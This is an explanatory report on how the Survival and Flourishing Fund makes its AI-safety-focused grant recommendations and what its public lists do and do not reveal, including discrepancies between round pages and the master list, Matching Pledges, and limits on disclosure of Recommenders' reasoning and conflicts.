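# What the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes public about its grants

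## What is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and what does it publish?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the evaluation of grant applications for a few wealthy donors, and most of the money goes to work on AI safety. Its stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and its recipients also include groups working on biosecurity, longevity and food supply after disasters. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype. In 2026 SFF listed Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as a second donor.

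SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. BERI had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had co-founded BERI, set SFF up with Tallinn's support and helped design its method of choosing grants. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects and evaluates applications so that donors can decide where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) states in its FAQ that SFF is a website, is "not a grantmaking entity", and distributes no grants. A company with a similar name, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), runs the software and the operations, with Tallinn as its primary client. SFF therefore publishes mostly a record of recommendations.

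### How a round works

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". In the round covered by SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, assessed applications for one donor, or Funder, Tallinn. For each application, a Recommender enters a marginal utility function, a curve showing the value of giving an organisation one more dollar when it already has a certain amount. The curve would normally slope downwards, since the first $100,000 might keep a small group alive while the tenth $100,000 might add little. The Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves as they go. Meanwhile, the Funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing the value of deferring to each of them on where another dollar should go.

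Software turns all these curves into grant amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the algorithm for a 2023 round, which cycles through the Recommenders and assigns money at each turn according to that Recommender's curves. In 2025, the Funder could make final adjustments to the results.

Because there is no vote, an organisation can receive a large sum without broad support if one Recommender is keen on it and the Funder defers heavily to that Recommender. SFF designed the system to favour applications that one Recommender strongly supports over those that everybody mildly likes. In 2025 it also ran a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves averaged everyone's. This evaluator accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

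Since 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has divided the Recommenders in its main round into tracks, with six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. According to SFF's 2026 application announcement, the Freedom Track is meant to counter concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track to use AI "to empower the disempowered". Applicants can flag their application for either one, but every Recommender may evaluate every eligible application. In 2025, Freedom Track Recommenders directed $13.99 million, compared with an estimate of $2–4 million, while applications flagged only for freedom received $1.11 million from all Recommenders combined.

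### Speculation Grants, Matching Pledges and the Initiative Committee

A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for some applicants. For these applicants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offers Speculation Grants, which it describes in *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025). In February 2025, about 40 Speculators shared a budget of roughly $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Any Speculator can approve a grant alone, in principle within a week of the request.

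A Speculation Grant works as an advance on the next round's recommendation. If an organisation receives a Speculation Grant of $Y and the next round recommends a total of $Z, the further payment is max(0, Z − Y). For example, an organisation that received $50,000 and is later recommended $200,000 gets another $150,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, it gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000.

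SFF also uses the round to test the Speculator. In SFF's example, a Speculator with a budget of $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant. Based on the Recommenders' curves, the grant is later valued at $33,000, measured against the best dollar spent in the round. Tallinn has set aside enough to credit Speculators with three times such values, so the Speculator gets back $99,000 of budget and now has $249,000 to direct. The budget is a spreadsheet entry that records how far SFF plans to follow the Speculator's suggestions, and none of it is personal income.

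Speculation Grants are also the usual way into a round. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. An application without one is evaluated only if a Recommender adds it by hand, which is rare.

Matching Pledges date from 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* defines them as a Funder's promise to match what a recipient raises from other donors by a deadline. The applicant chooses the deadline, the matching rate (from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar), and a baseline sum to receive as an ordinary grant before any matching starts. For example, if the baseline is $35,000 and the largest possible pledge is $100,000, a recommendation of $100,000 becomes a $35,000 grant and a $65,000 pledge. A recommendation of $250,000 becomes the full $100,000 pledge and a $150,000 ordinary grant.

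An applicant who accepts a lower matching rate gets more weight in the round but has to do more fundraising afterwards. The software estimates the value of the funding with the outside donations included, divides that by the value without them, and multiplies the Recommenders' curves for that applicant by the result. Donations from the Funder, or from bodies that the Funder finances, do not count towards the match. The Funder, not SFF, makes the matching pledges, which are not legally binding.

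The Initiative Committee works outside the S-Process and takes no applications. It approaches organisations itself, sometimes with a project already in mind. SFF's *initiative committee* page describes discussions among Tallinn, Critch and Eric Rogstad, a software engineer who advises SFF, together with two to five anonymous voters who approve or reject each grant. The committee's listed grants for 2024, the year it started, total roughly $16.5 million, compared with $19.86 million for that year's main S-Process round. The committee's largest listed grant that year was $4 million to the Quebec AI institute Mila.

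### Who pays, and what tax filings would reveal

Most of the money for charities in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds passes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants that the charity then legally makes. SFF keeps one under its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and occasionally uses others. SFC pays the Initiative Committee's grants and also handles grants to for-profit companies, which can apply to SFF if they are based in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. A single round can therefore lead to payments from several legal entities, none of which is SFF.

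Without SFF's lists, an outsider would struggle to trace these payments through American tax filings. A charity that sponsors donor-advised funds files a public yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service. On Schedule D, it reports how many such funds it holds and the totals paid into and out of them. On Schedule I, it lists the domestic organisations to which it gave more than $5,000 during the year, with the amounts. Neither schedule shows which fund a grant came from. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation serves many donors, so a reader of its return could find a payment to an AI safety charity without knowing whether Tallinn or another donor had recommended it.

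The recipients' tax returns do not fill this gap, because public charities can remove donors' names from the copies they release. Even less is public on the side of SFC, which SFF describes as a public benefit corporation. In the United States, that usually means a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, and such companies do not file Form 990.

Disclosure required by law would therefore reveal only some of the recipients and amounts, a year or more late and mixed in with other people's giving. SFF chooses to publish the rest: the Funder's name beside each recommendation, the round it came from, the split between tracks, the terms of each Matching Pledge, and the names of Recommenders who agree to be named.

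### The documents

SFF puts nearly everything on its own website, in these forms:

- A round page announces the results of one round. The 2025 page has the method, the willing Recommenders' names, several breakdowns of the total, and a table with each organisation's recommendation by track.
- The master list, on the home page, gathers recommendations from all rounds since 2019 into one table, along with Initiative Committee grants. It has columns for the round, the Funder, the organisation, the amount, the charity that receives the money and the purpose, which is usually "General support".
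- The Initiative Committee has a shorter list of its own.
- Pages of further funding opportunities, which SFF has published for the 2024 and 2025 rounds, are for other donors. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF reran the simulation with $5 million and then $15 million more to give away. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 more in the first case and $1.21 million more in the second.
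- Application announcements come out before a round and contain its themes, estimated budget, number of Recommenders and deadlines. The one for 2026 also obliges grantees, by default, to release their work under open licences.
- The FAQ and the programme pages hold the standing rules on eligibility, payment, Speculation Grants and matching. Applicants can learn there, for instance, that SFF offers feedback only to those it recommends.
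- An older page, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, lists individual Speculation Grants from the years when the programme had about $4 million.
- Operational updates are occasional. In the latest, *What to Expect from SFC*, the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, writes about changes to its tools and process and its plans heading into 2027.

Written reasons for particular grants do not appear among these standard documents.

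### The scale

SFF estimates how much it will distribute before a round and publishes the total afterwards. The figures below come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, except for the last two rounds, whose totals come from SFF's 2025 round page and home page.

| Round | Estimate ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | 1–2 | 2.01 |
| 2020, first half | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 |
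| 2020, second half | 2.5–3 | 3.63 |
| 2021, first half | 9–10 | 9.76 |
| 2021, second half | 8–12 | 9.61 |
| 2022, first half | 5–10 | 8.06 |
| 2022, second half | 8 | 10 |
| 2023, first half | 10 | 21 |
| 2023, second half | 9–21 | 21.29 |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 |
| 2024, hardware safeguards for AI chips | 1–4 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 |
| 2026, Main Round | 14–28 | 63.64 |

The thirteen totals add up to about $210 million, excluding the Initiative Committee. This includes $9.62 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which SFF counted in its 2023 results at Tallinn's request. Every round since the second half of 2022 has ended above its estimate, so the estimates are better read as minimums than as forecasts. The recent totals are amounts SFF expects donors to pay. Some of that money depends on what recipients do, including about $9.7 million in Matching Pledges in the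 2025 total.

Much of the jump in 2026 came from the second donor, Moskovitz. SFF's application announcement had named only Tallinn as Funder, but Moskovitz appears in 70 of the 115 rows for that round in the master list. Rows with two Funders also have two amounts, in the same order. If each amount is matched to its Funder that way, the rows total about $29 million from Moskovitz and $34 million from Tallinn, including about $9 million of Tallinn's money in Matching Pledges. Tallinn's share alone would have exceeded the top of the estimate.

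SFF also opened three smaller theme rounds in 2026, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. It estimated $2–4 million for each and expected to announce the recommendations by the end of November. As of 16 November, its home page showed no results from any of the three rounds.

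## What do the grant lists show, and how can they mislead?

Most rows of the master list are easy to read. For example, the 2025 round lists $750,000 from Jaan Tallinn to the forecasting site Metaculus for general support. The 2026 rows are harder to read because many of them combine two Funders and two kinds of money.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's master list of 16 November 2026, the latest row for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, lists the source as "Jaan Tallinn & Dustin Moskovitz" and the amount as "$178,000 +$493,000‡ and $3,011,000". The word "and" separates the two Funders' amounts, and the double dagger marks a Matching Pledge. Tallinn's part is therefore an ordinary recommendation of $178,000 plus a pledge of up to $493,000, and Moskovitz's part is $3,011,000. The row totals $3,682,000, of which $3,189,000 does not depend on Lightcone's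 own fundraising.

The list has no note on the order of the amounts, but an older round supports this reading. In the list for the second half of 2023, the row for the research group AI Impacts has "FLI and Jaan Tallinn" as its source and "$162,000 and $179,000" as its amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) puts the same sums in separate columns on its page for that round, with $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and $179,000 from Tallinn.

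### Reading the columns

The number of rows in the lists can differ from the number of grants. In the early rounds, each Funder usually had a separate row. LessWrong therefore appears three times in the first half of 2020, with $290,000 from SFF's donor-advised fund, $110,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from another donor, Jed McCaleb. Since late 2023, joint recommendations have shared a row.

Organisations also change their names. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, first appears as Alpenglow Group Limited. A search for its current name misses three rows from 2021 and 2022, which account for $2.81 million of the $6.37 million recommended to it in total.

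The receiving charity is often a fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project without charitable status. In the 2025 round, the sponsor Ashgro, Inc. is listed for seven projects and shares the listing for an eighth. For several years Lightcone's money went to the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning skills, so adding up that charity's rows would credit it with $5.94 million meant for Lightcone. In one 2024 row, for the Center for Law and AI Risk, the entry was still only "Pledged" in November 2026.

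The purpose column is more informative for some companies and for Initiative Committee grants than for ordinary charities. For instance, the committee's $300,000 grant to the Center for AI Safety was for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that controls technology exports.

Symbols can also mislead, because their meaning depends on the page. The master list's only note defines the double dagger as a Matching Pledge, but the symbol also appears beside the two charities that share a 2024 grant, which was made before Matching Pledges existed. On the page for late 2023, it marks the first instalment of a grant from Lightspeed Grants.

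### What a round page adds

A round page shows the components of a recommendation. The master list gives METR's 2025 amount as "$120,000 +$428,000‡", a total of $548,000. On the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round page, as it stood on 3 June 2026, that total consists of $192,000 from the Main Track, $265,000 from the Freedom Track, $15,000 from the Fairness Track and $76,000 from the simulated average Recommender. The page also identifies the $120,000 as a Speculation Grant. A second table gives the terms of the pledge, under which Tallinn would match outside donations dollar for dollar until 30 September 2026.

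The round page for 2025 also breaks down the total by payment status.

| Status of the money in the 2025 round | $ million |
|---|---|
| Recommended, payment pending | 18.42 |
| Recommended as Matching Pledges | 8.83 |
| Recommended, already paid as Speculation Grants | 6.15 |
| Awarded earlier as Speculation Grants, payable only if matched | 0.88 |
| Awarded earlier as Speculation Grants, payment pending | 0.05 |
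| **Total recommended** | **34.33** |
| Speculation Grants above the recommendation, already paid | 0.59 |
| **Total expected to be distributed** | **34.92** |

By this count, recipients already had $6.74 million, less than a fifth of the final total. SFF also warns that Tallinn might not finalise some recommendations if they prove difficult or slow to carry out. In *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF describes totals up to the first half of 2023 as funding "distributed" and later totals as funding "expected to be distributed".

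### Which pledges did recipients claim?

About 28% of the money recommended in 2025, or $9.71 million, depended on matching. Each applicant chose its own matching rate, which determined how much it had to raise from other donors. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, chose $0.25 for each outside dollar, so it had to raise $2.78 million to collect its full $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose $3 for each outside dollar, so it had to raise $90,000 to collect $270,000. Across the 29 pledges in the table, recipients would have had to raise about $15.4 million from other donors to claim the full $8.83 million.

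The deadlines ran from 31 December 2025 to 30 September 2026. In November 2026, after all of them had passed, the master list still showed the original pledge amounts. Neither it nor the round page has a column for money claimed, so a lapsed pledge looks the same as one that Tallinn paid in full. To tell them apart, a reader would have to ask the recipients or look for their fundraising reports.

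### When the Speculation Grant was larger

Speculation Grants can make the amounts on the master list too low. In 2025, seven of these grants were larger than the amount the round recommended, and the recipients kept the full sum.

| Organisation | Recommendation | Speculation Grant | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $85,000 | $235,000 | $150,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $289,000 | $433,911 | $144,911 |
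| Secure AI Project | $383,000 | $520,000 | $137,000 |
| Vitalism Charity Project | $220,000 | $340,000 | $120,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $60,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $210,000 | $8,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,269,000** | **$1,858,911** | **$589,911** |

The excess matches the $0.59 million in SFF's breakdown. But for all seven, the master list gives only the recommended amount, so it understates what these recipients were due by almost a third.

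For 2024 the master list follows the opposite rule. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) also includes seven Speculation Grants that exceeded the recommendation, by a total of $847,256, and the master list gives the higher figure for all seven. The largest gap was at the Australian National University, where a laboratory working on machine intelligence and normative theory had received $480,000 and the round recommended $32,000.

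The same column therefore shows the amount due in one year's list and the amount recommended in the next, which can create a false trend. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute's funding appears to fall by two-thirds, from $260,000 in 2024 to $85,000 in 2025. The amount it was due fell by about 10%, from $260,000 to $235,000.

### Differences between the pages

Three other 2025 recommendations have the same total on the round page and the master list but are split differently. For Lightcone, the round page shows a total of $1,311,000, including a $500,000 pledge and a $150,000 Speculation Grant. The master list shows $661,000 in ordinary money and a $650,000 pledge, so it counts the Speculation Grant as part of the pledge. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, the pledge is $1,392,000 on the round page but $1,607,000, the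 whole recommendation, on the master list. The difference is again the Speculation Grant. For Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, the master list counts $195,000 of the $205,000 Speculation Grant as a pledge.

These Speculation Grants probably carried matching conditions themselves, like the $0.88 million in the breakdown above. If so, the master list is more accurate in showing that MIRI could count on nothing without outside donations, whereas a reader of the round page's main table might assume that $215,000 was secure. The three rows account for $560,000 of the $0.88 million, and neither page names the recipients of the other $320,000.

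Names also differ between the round page and the master list. The round page lists $100,000 for the Open Memetics Institute, with Sentinel Research as the receiving charity. The master list doesn't include the institute for 2025, but it lists an "Epistemic Garden" with the same amount and charity, which suggests the project was renamed. The round page also lists a University of Toronto research group, which the master list shows as a joint group with the University of Michigan, with the money split between the two universities.

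A round page is sometimes more current than the master list. The master list's 2025 row for the Centre for Effective Altruism gives Effective Ventures Foundation USA as the receiving charity, while the round page gives Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc., which is also the name in the master list's 2026 row.

SFF says on the round page that details may change as applicants send updates about their sponsors or purposes. Neither page has a change log, so readers cannot see what was edited. On 16 November 2026, SFF listed the Beacon Institute for Global Catastrophic Risk as the receiving charity for a project of the Agent Foundations Field Network. By 21 November, it had changed the charity to Principles of Intelligence without a note. Anyone who cites a row should record the date they viewed it or save a copy.

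### Totals that differ from the rows

In five of the rounds below, the rows add up to the total SFF announced, to within rounding, but in others the two differ widely. The sums of rows include Matching Pledges at their full value.

| Round | Announced total ($ million) | Sum of master-list rows ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | 2.01 | 0.92 |
| 2020, first half | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 2020, second half | 3.63 | 3.61 |
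| 2021, first half | 9.76 | 9.76 |
| 2021, second half | 9.61 | 9.61 |
| 2022, first half | 8.06 | 8.72 |
| 2022, second half | 10 | 9.50 |
| 2023, first half | 21 | 20.08 |
| 2023, second half | 21.29 | 11.16 |
| 2024 | 19.86 | 19.86 |
| 2024, hardware safeguards for AI chips | 4.1 | 4.10 |
| 2025 | 34.92 | 34.33 |
| 2026, Main Round | 63.64 | 63.14 |

The 2025 gap is the $0.59 million in excess Speculation Grants, and the similar gap in 2026 may have the same cause. In the first half of 2022, the rows exceed the announced total by $0.66 million, perhaps because SFF added recommendations later. For the fourth quarter of 2019, the rows cover less than half of the announced total. The master list also has six rows from the third quarter of 2019, totaling $0.88 million, but SFF's announcements give no total for that quarter.

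The second half of 2023 has by far the largest gap. SFF recommended $9.16 million through its own process in that round. It added $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants and $2.51 million in earlier grants that exceeded the recommendations, for a total of $21.29 million. The master list has 47 rows for the round, totaling $11.16 million.

The entries for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, show which money is missing. The master list shows $643,000 for Apollo. The round page shows $490,000 through SFF, $115,331 through SFC, and $277,169 from Lightspeed in two instalments. The master list total equals the first two sums plus Lightspeed's second instalment of $37,669, so it omits the first instalment of $239,500.

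Other organisations follow the same pattern, and dozens of people and projects that only Lightspeed funded have no row. The master list includes about $2 million of Lightspeed's $9.62 million.

It also leaves out the $2.51 million in earlier grants. The largest part of that comes from a $1 million award that Tallinn made on his own to the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The round recommended $223,000 for the group, which is the figure in the master list.

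For late 2023, a reader who wants a record of SFF's own process, or of everything in the announced total, therefore has to use the round page instead of the master list.

### Grants outside the rounds

Initiative Committee grants appear in the master list only for 2024, in 28 rows that add up to $16.61 million. Leaving them out can understate a recipient's total. Lightcone, for example, is listed with $513,500 from the main 2024 round and another $1.92 million from the committee that year. Two of the 28 rows are identical, each with $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros to build prototypes of hardware safeguards for AI chips. They could be two payments or one payment entered twice.

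SFF warns above the table that recent recommendations might not be listed yet, so the lack of committee rows for 2025 and 2026 does not show that the committee stopped making grants.

Conversely, a reader could mistake the simulated amounts in SFF's lists of further funding opportunities for recommendations. The lists include $360,000 for the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, which has no entry in the 2025 round.

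### Tallinn's own figures

Tallinn also publishes yearly totals of his giving, which allow a rough check on how much of it SFF's lists cover. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million in "endpoint grants" in 2024, apparently meaning grants to final recipients, plus $2 million for administration and software. The year's giving completed a five-year pledge tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. The pledge required $42 million for 2024, which is 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, $2,100.

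SFF's lists for 2024 contain about $39.2 million from Tallinn: $19.86 million in the main round, $2.70 million in the round on hardware safeguards and $16.61 million through the Initiative Committee. His own total is about $12 million higher. Some of the difference may be giving that never went through SFF. Some may also be due to timing, because Tallinn mentions 2024 grants that were "slow to disburse", and a grant made in one year can be paid in another.

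A copy of SFF's home page on Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, preserves SFF's own yearly totals. The $41 million for 2024 is consistent with the combined total of the two rounds and the committee's grants, including money from other Funders. The $33 million for 2023 is consistent with that year's announced totals only if Lightspeed is excluded. The $16 million for 2022 is harder to explain, because that year's two announced totals add up to about $18 million.

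## Who is named, and how much of the reasoning is public?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists a funding source for every grant, lets each Recommender stay anonymous, and publishes almost no explanation of individual decisions. Readers can infer some of the reasoning from the numbers, and a few Recommenders have written about their own choices.

### Funders

In 2019, the only funding source in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's master list was its own donor-advised fund. Jaan Tallinn first appeared under his own name in 2020, with Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. From 2022, Tallinn was usually the only Funder. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) joined him in late 2023, and again in the 2024 round on hardware safeguards, along with the biotechnology entrepreneur Blake Borgeson. Dustin Moskovitz followed in 2026.

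| Source in the master list | Years | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 2020–2026 | 177.5 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 2026 | 29.0 |
| SFF's donor-advised fund | 2019–2020 | 2.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2023–2024 | 2.5 |
| Jed McCaleb | 2020–2021 | 1.0 |
| The Casey and Family Foundation | 2021 | 0.5 |
| Blake Borgeson | 2024 | 0.4 |
| "SAF" | 2020 | 0.2 |

These sums include Initiative Committee grants and the full value of Matching Pledges. Tallinn accounts for 83% of the money. The list does not explain "SAF", which appears once, beside a grant to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

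The list includes both Funders and recipients, so it shows some of the ties between them. FLI, which Tallinn co-founded, received $640,000 through SFF in 2019 and 2020, before becoming a Funder.

The 2026 rows also show where the two Funders differed. METR was due up to $2.2 million from Tallinn and nothing from Moskovitz, while Moskovitz provided most of Lightcone's money. The list includes no reason for either split. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did publish Tallinn's philanthropic priorities in its 2026 application announcement, which gives readers a general guide to his funding, although recommenders can support work outside those priorities.

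### Recommenders, voters and advisers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants in its FAQ that a round's outcome varies with who reviews it, so the Recommenders' names are useful information. According to the fund's round pages, six of twelve Recommenders agreed to publish their names in 2024, and nine of twelve agreed in 2025.

| Track | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd, Deger Turan, three anonymous | Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two anonymous |
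| Freedom | Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz, one anonymous | Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz, one anonymous |
| Fairness | Irene Solaiman, two anonymous | Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár, Irene Solaiman |

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter mostly about AI, has also identified himself as a participant in the 2026 round, his fourth. He reports on it in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

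A single anonymous Recommender can have a lot of influence in a small track. Nobody outside the process can tell how much of the Freedom Track's $13.99 million in 2025 its anonymous member directed.

The Initiative Committee is less open. All its voters are anonymous, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes no vote counts.

In 2026 SFC, SFF's operating company, also began consulting outside organisations. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC asked nine organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. Their opinions do not bind SFC, but SFC can refuse to process a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. SFC initially told Recommenders that the panel could veto grants, which its chief executive later called a miscommunication.

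Four members of the panel agreed to be named publicly: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All but the Center for Human-Compatible AI are also listed in the 2026 main round, for a total of $2.4 million. SFC chose organisations that work in the same areas as the proposals, so the members know the field but may also compete with the applicants. SFC typically shares the number of positive and negative opinions with Recommenders and Speculators, and individual answers only with its staff and the Funders. The public master list includes neither the counts nor the answers, and it does not show which proposals SFC turned down.

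### What the numbers reveal about the reasoning

Even the entries in the purpose column that go beyond "General support" only describe what the money is for, not why the applicant deserved it. For example, a 2026 row for Pronomos Capital Management contains the phrase "education and advocacy for self-governing jurisdictions" but no assessment of the firm's work.

The amounts by track are more informative. In 2025, FAR AI, which does technical AI safety research, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, the simulated average. PIBBSS, a research organisation now called Principles of Intelligence, received $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated average. FAR AI therefore probably had broad support, while PIBBSS had at least one strong supporter in the Freedom Track.

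PIBBSS's pattern was more common. The simulated average gave nothing to 57 of the 88 recommendations in 2025, and 30 of the 88 got all their money from one track. This fits the Survival and Flourishing Fund's warning that the recommendations do not represent the group's "average" opinion, so a large grant is not a joint judgment by twelve people.

A track's Recommenders may also give zero to an application they like, because they have less reason to add money once another Recommender has covered most of the organisation's needs.

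The track totals also give a rough idea of how far Tallinn deferred to each group. SFF does not publish his curves for the Recommenders, but dividing each track's total by its number of members gives these averages:

| Track | Average per Recommender, 2024 ($ million) | Average per Recommender, 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 1.96 | 2.50 |
| Freedom | 1.10 | 4.66 |
| Fairness | 0.75 | 0.60 |

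The Freedom Track's average more than quadrupled between the two years, while the Fairness Track's fell. Tallinn seems to have given much more weight to at least one Freedom Track Recommender in 2025, but the averages don't identify which one. He could also adjust the final amounts himself.

Asterisks are the only public sign of disagreement. On the 2025 round page, one asterisk means a Recommender wished to "publicly disendorse" the recommendation, and two mean at least two did. Zig Zag Technology has one beside its $30,000, all from the Freedom Track. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, has two beside its $667,000. Of that, $559,000 came from the Main Track and $108,000 from the simulated average, despite the objections. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, had two asterisks beside $119,000 from the Freedom Track.

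SFF does not say who objected or why. The master list leaves the asterisks out, so a reader who uses only that list would not know that anyone had objected. The lack of an asterisk is weak evidence of agreement, because Recommenders choose whether to object in public.

At the start of a 2021 round, recommenders had a stronger way to object. Any one of them could keep a grant off the public list, although the money would still go out. They unanimously gave up this power because they wanted the list to be transparent and worried that not vetoing a grant would look like endorsing it. If earlier rounds had the same rule, it might explain some of the rows missing from 2019. The current round pages still describe their tables as containing "most" of the final recommendations.

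The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) pages of further funding opportunities give some indication of where additional money would go. In the simulations for the 2025 page, MIRI would have received $160,000 of an extra $15 million, compared with $1.21 million for METR, although MIRI's original recommendation was almost three times as large as METR's. At those funding levels, the Recommenders with the most influence apparently saw more value in giving further money to METR than to MIRI. Another donor could find this more useful than the original amounts, though SFF does not explain there what METR would have done with the money.

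### What Recommenders have published

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets its Recommenders disclose more than it publishes itself. Under the rules on its 2025 round page, Recommenders may publish their own initial and final inputs in any form, as long as they protect colleagues who asked for anonymity and respect applicants' privacy. They may publish even if the figures would make it easier to work out a colleague's inputs, although SFF discourages deliberate attempts to do so.

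Mowshowitz has used this freedom the most. After his first round, in 2021, he wrote at length about the process and his views of the applicants. One was Ought, a nonprofit that built AI tools for researchers. He at first thought its work might be harmful, because the tools could speed up superficial research more than original thinking. After talking to others, he decided that it was probably good on balance, but he was not excited enough to fund it himself. Ought received $542,000 in that round, and the only explanation in its row of the grant list is "General Support".

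He also acknowledged that he had lost his notes on one applicant and worried that he had relied too much on other people's impressions when he decided not to fund it. The Recommenders had little time to investigate, so existing reputations influenced many decisions.

His later posts are mainly guides for donors. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) recalls seeing few great opportunities in 2021 but "an embarrassment of riches" three years later, with more than twice as many applications. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) found even more strong applications, many from organisations that were outgrowing what the round could support. These guides focus on organisations he thinks are doing good work, so readers learn less from them about why others failed. They also give only his opinions, which the other eleven Recommenders may not share.

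Another former Recommender has published a harsher account. *SFF is very suboptimal* praises the idea of letting Recommenders with different views compete for a Funder's support but criticises how SFF carries it out. SFF had told Recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks alone took much longer. For one task, the former Recommender recalls having an hour to look at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each from 0 to 4, which leaves 18 to 24 seconds per application. The post calls this example cherry-picked, and the scores only showed which applications a Recommender wanted to investigate further.

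### What SFF withholds

SFF does not publish a list of applicants or rejections. Based on the 150 to 200 applications in that account, roughly half or more of those that reach the Recommenders seem to get some money, since the 2025 round had 88 recommendations and the 2026 main round had 115. Many other applicants probably drop out earlier, when they fail to get a Speculation Grant, and the lists have no count of them.

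Individual Recommenders' curves and the Funders' curves also stay private unless their owners release them. The 2025 round page lists the size of each Speculation Grant but not the Speculator who approved it.

Unsuccessful applicants learn little more than the public does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives them no feedback, so they cannot tell whether Recommenders misunderstood the proposal, doubted the team or preferred other uses of the money. SFF suggests that they apply again because the next round will have some new Recommenders.

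SFF's grant lists also leave out results. SFF generally does not track what recipients do after a grant, and it leaves any reporting requirements to the organisation that pays the money. Some payers may receive reports, but the lists do not link to any. Readers can therefore see that an organisation got money in several rounds, but not whether its earlier results influenced later decisions.

### Can readers check for conflicts of interest?

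Two of the Main Track Recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, which was recommended $1,607,000 that round. It is somewhat reassuring that $1,561,000 of this came from the Freedom Track, where neither was a Recommender, and only $46,000 from the Main Track.

Whether either of them contributed to the $46,000 depends on SFF's conflict rules, which are not on the round page or in the FAQ. In the 2021 round, Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and the group voted on them. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not join other discussions of it or fund it. Mowshowitz wrote in 2026 that the core process had stayed the same since then, apart from a new preliminary evaluation. If the conflict rules also stayed the same, the $46,000 came from the other four Main Track Recommenders.

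Readers cannot confirm this from the public figures, which do not show individual inputs, who stepped aside, or how the simulated average treats a Recommender who cannot evaluate an application. Nothing published suggests that Bourgon or Soares broke a rule, but readers have to trust that they complied.

MIRI was also due to receive half of a $593,000 recommendation on behalf of a separate project, the Eisenstat Research Program. The Main Track provided $251,000 of the total. Anyone checking for conflicts of interest has to look at the charity receiving the money as well as the organisation it is meant for, and decide whether handling another project's money counts as an interest in that project.

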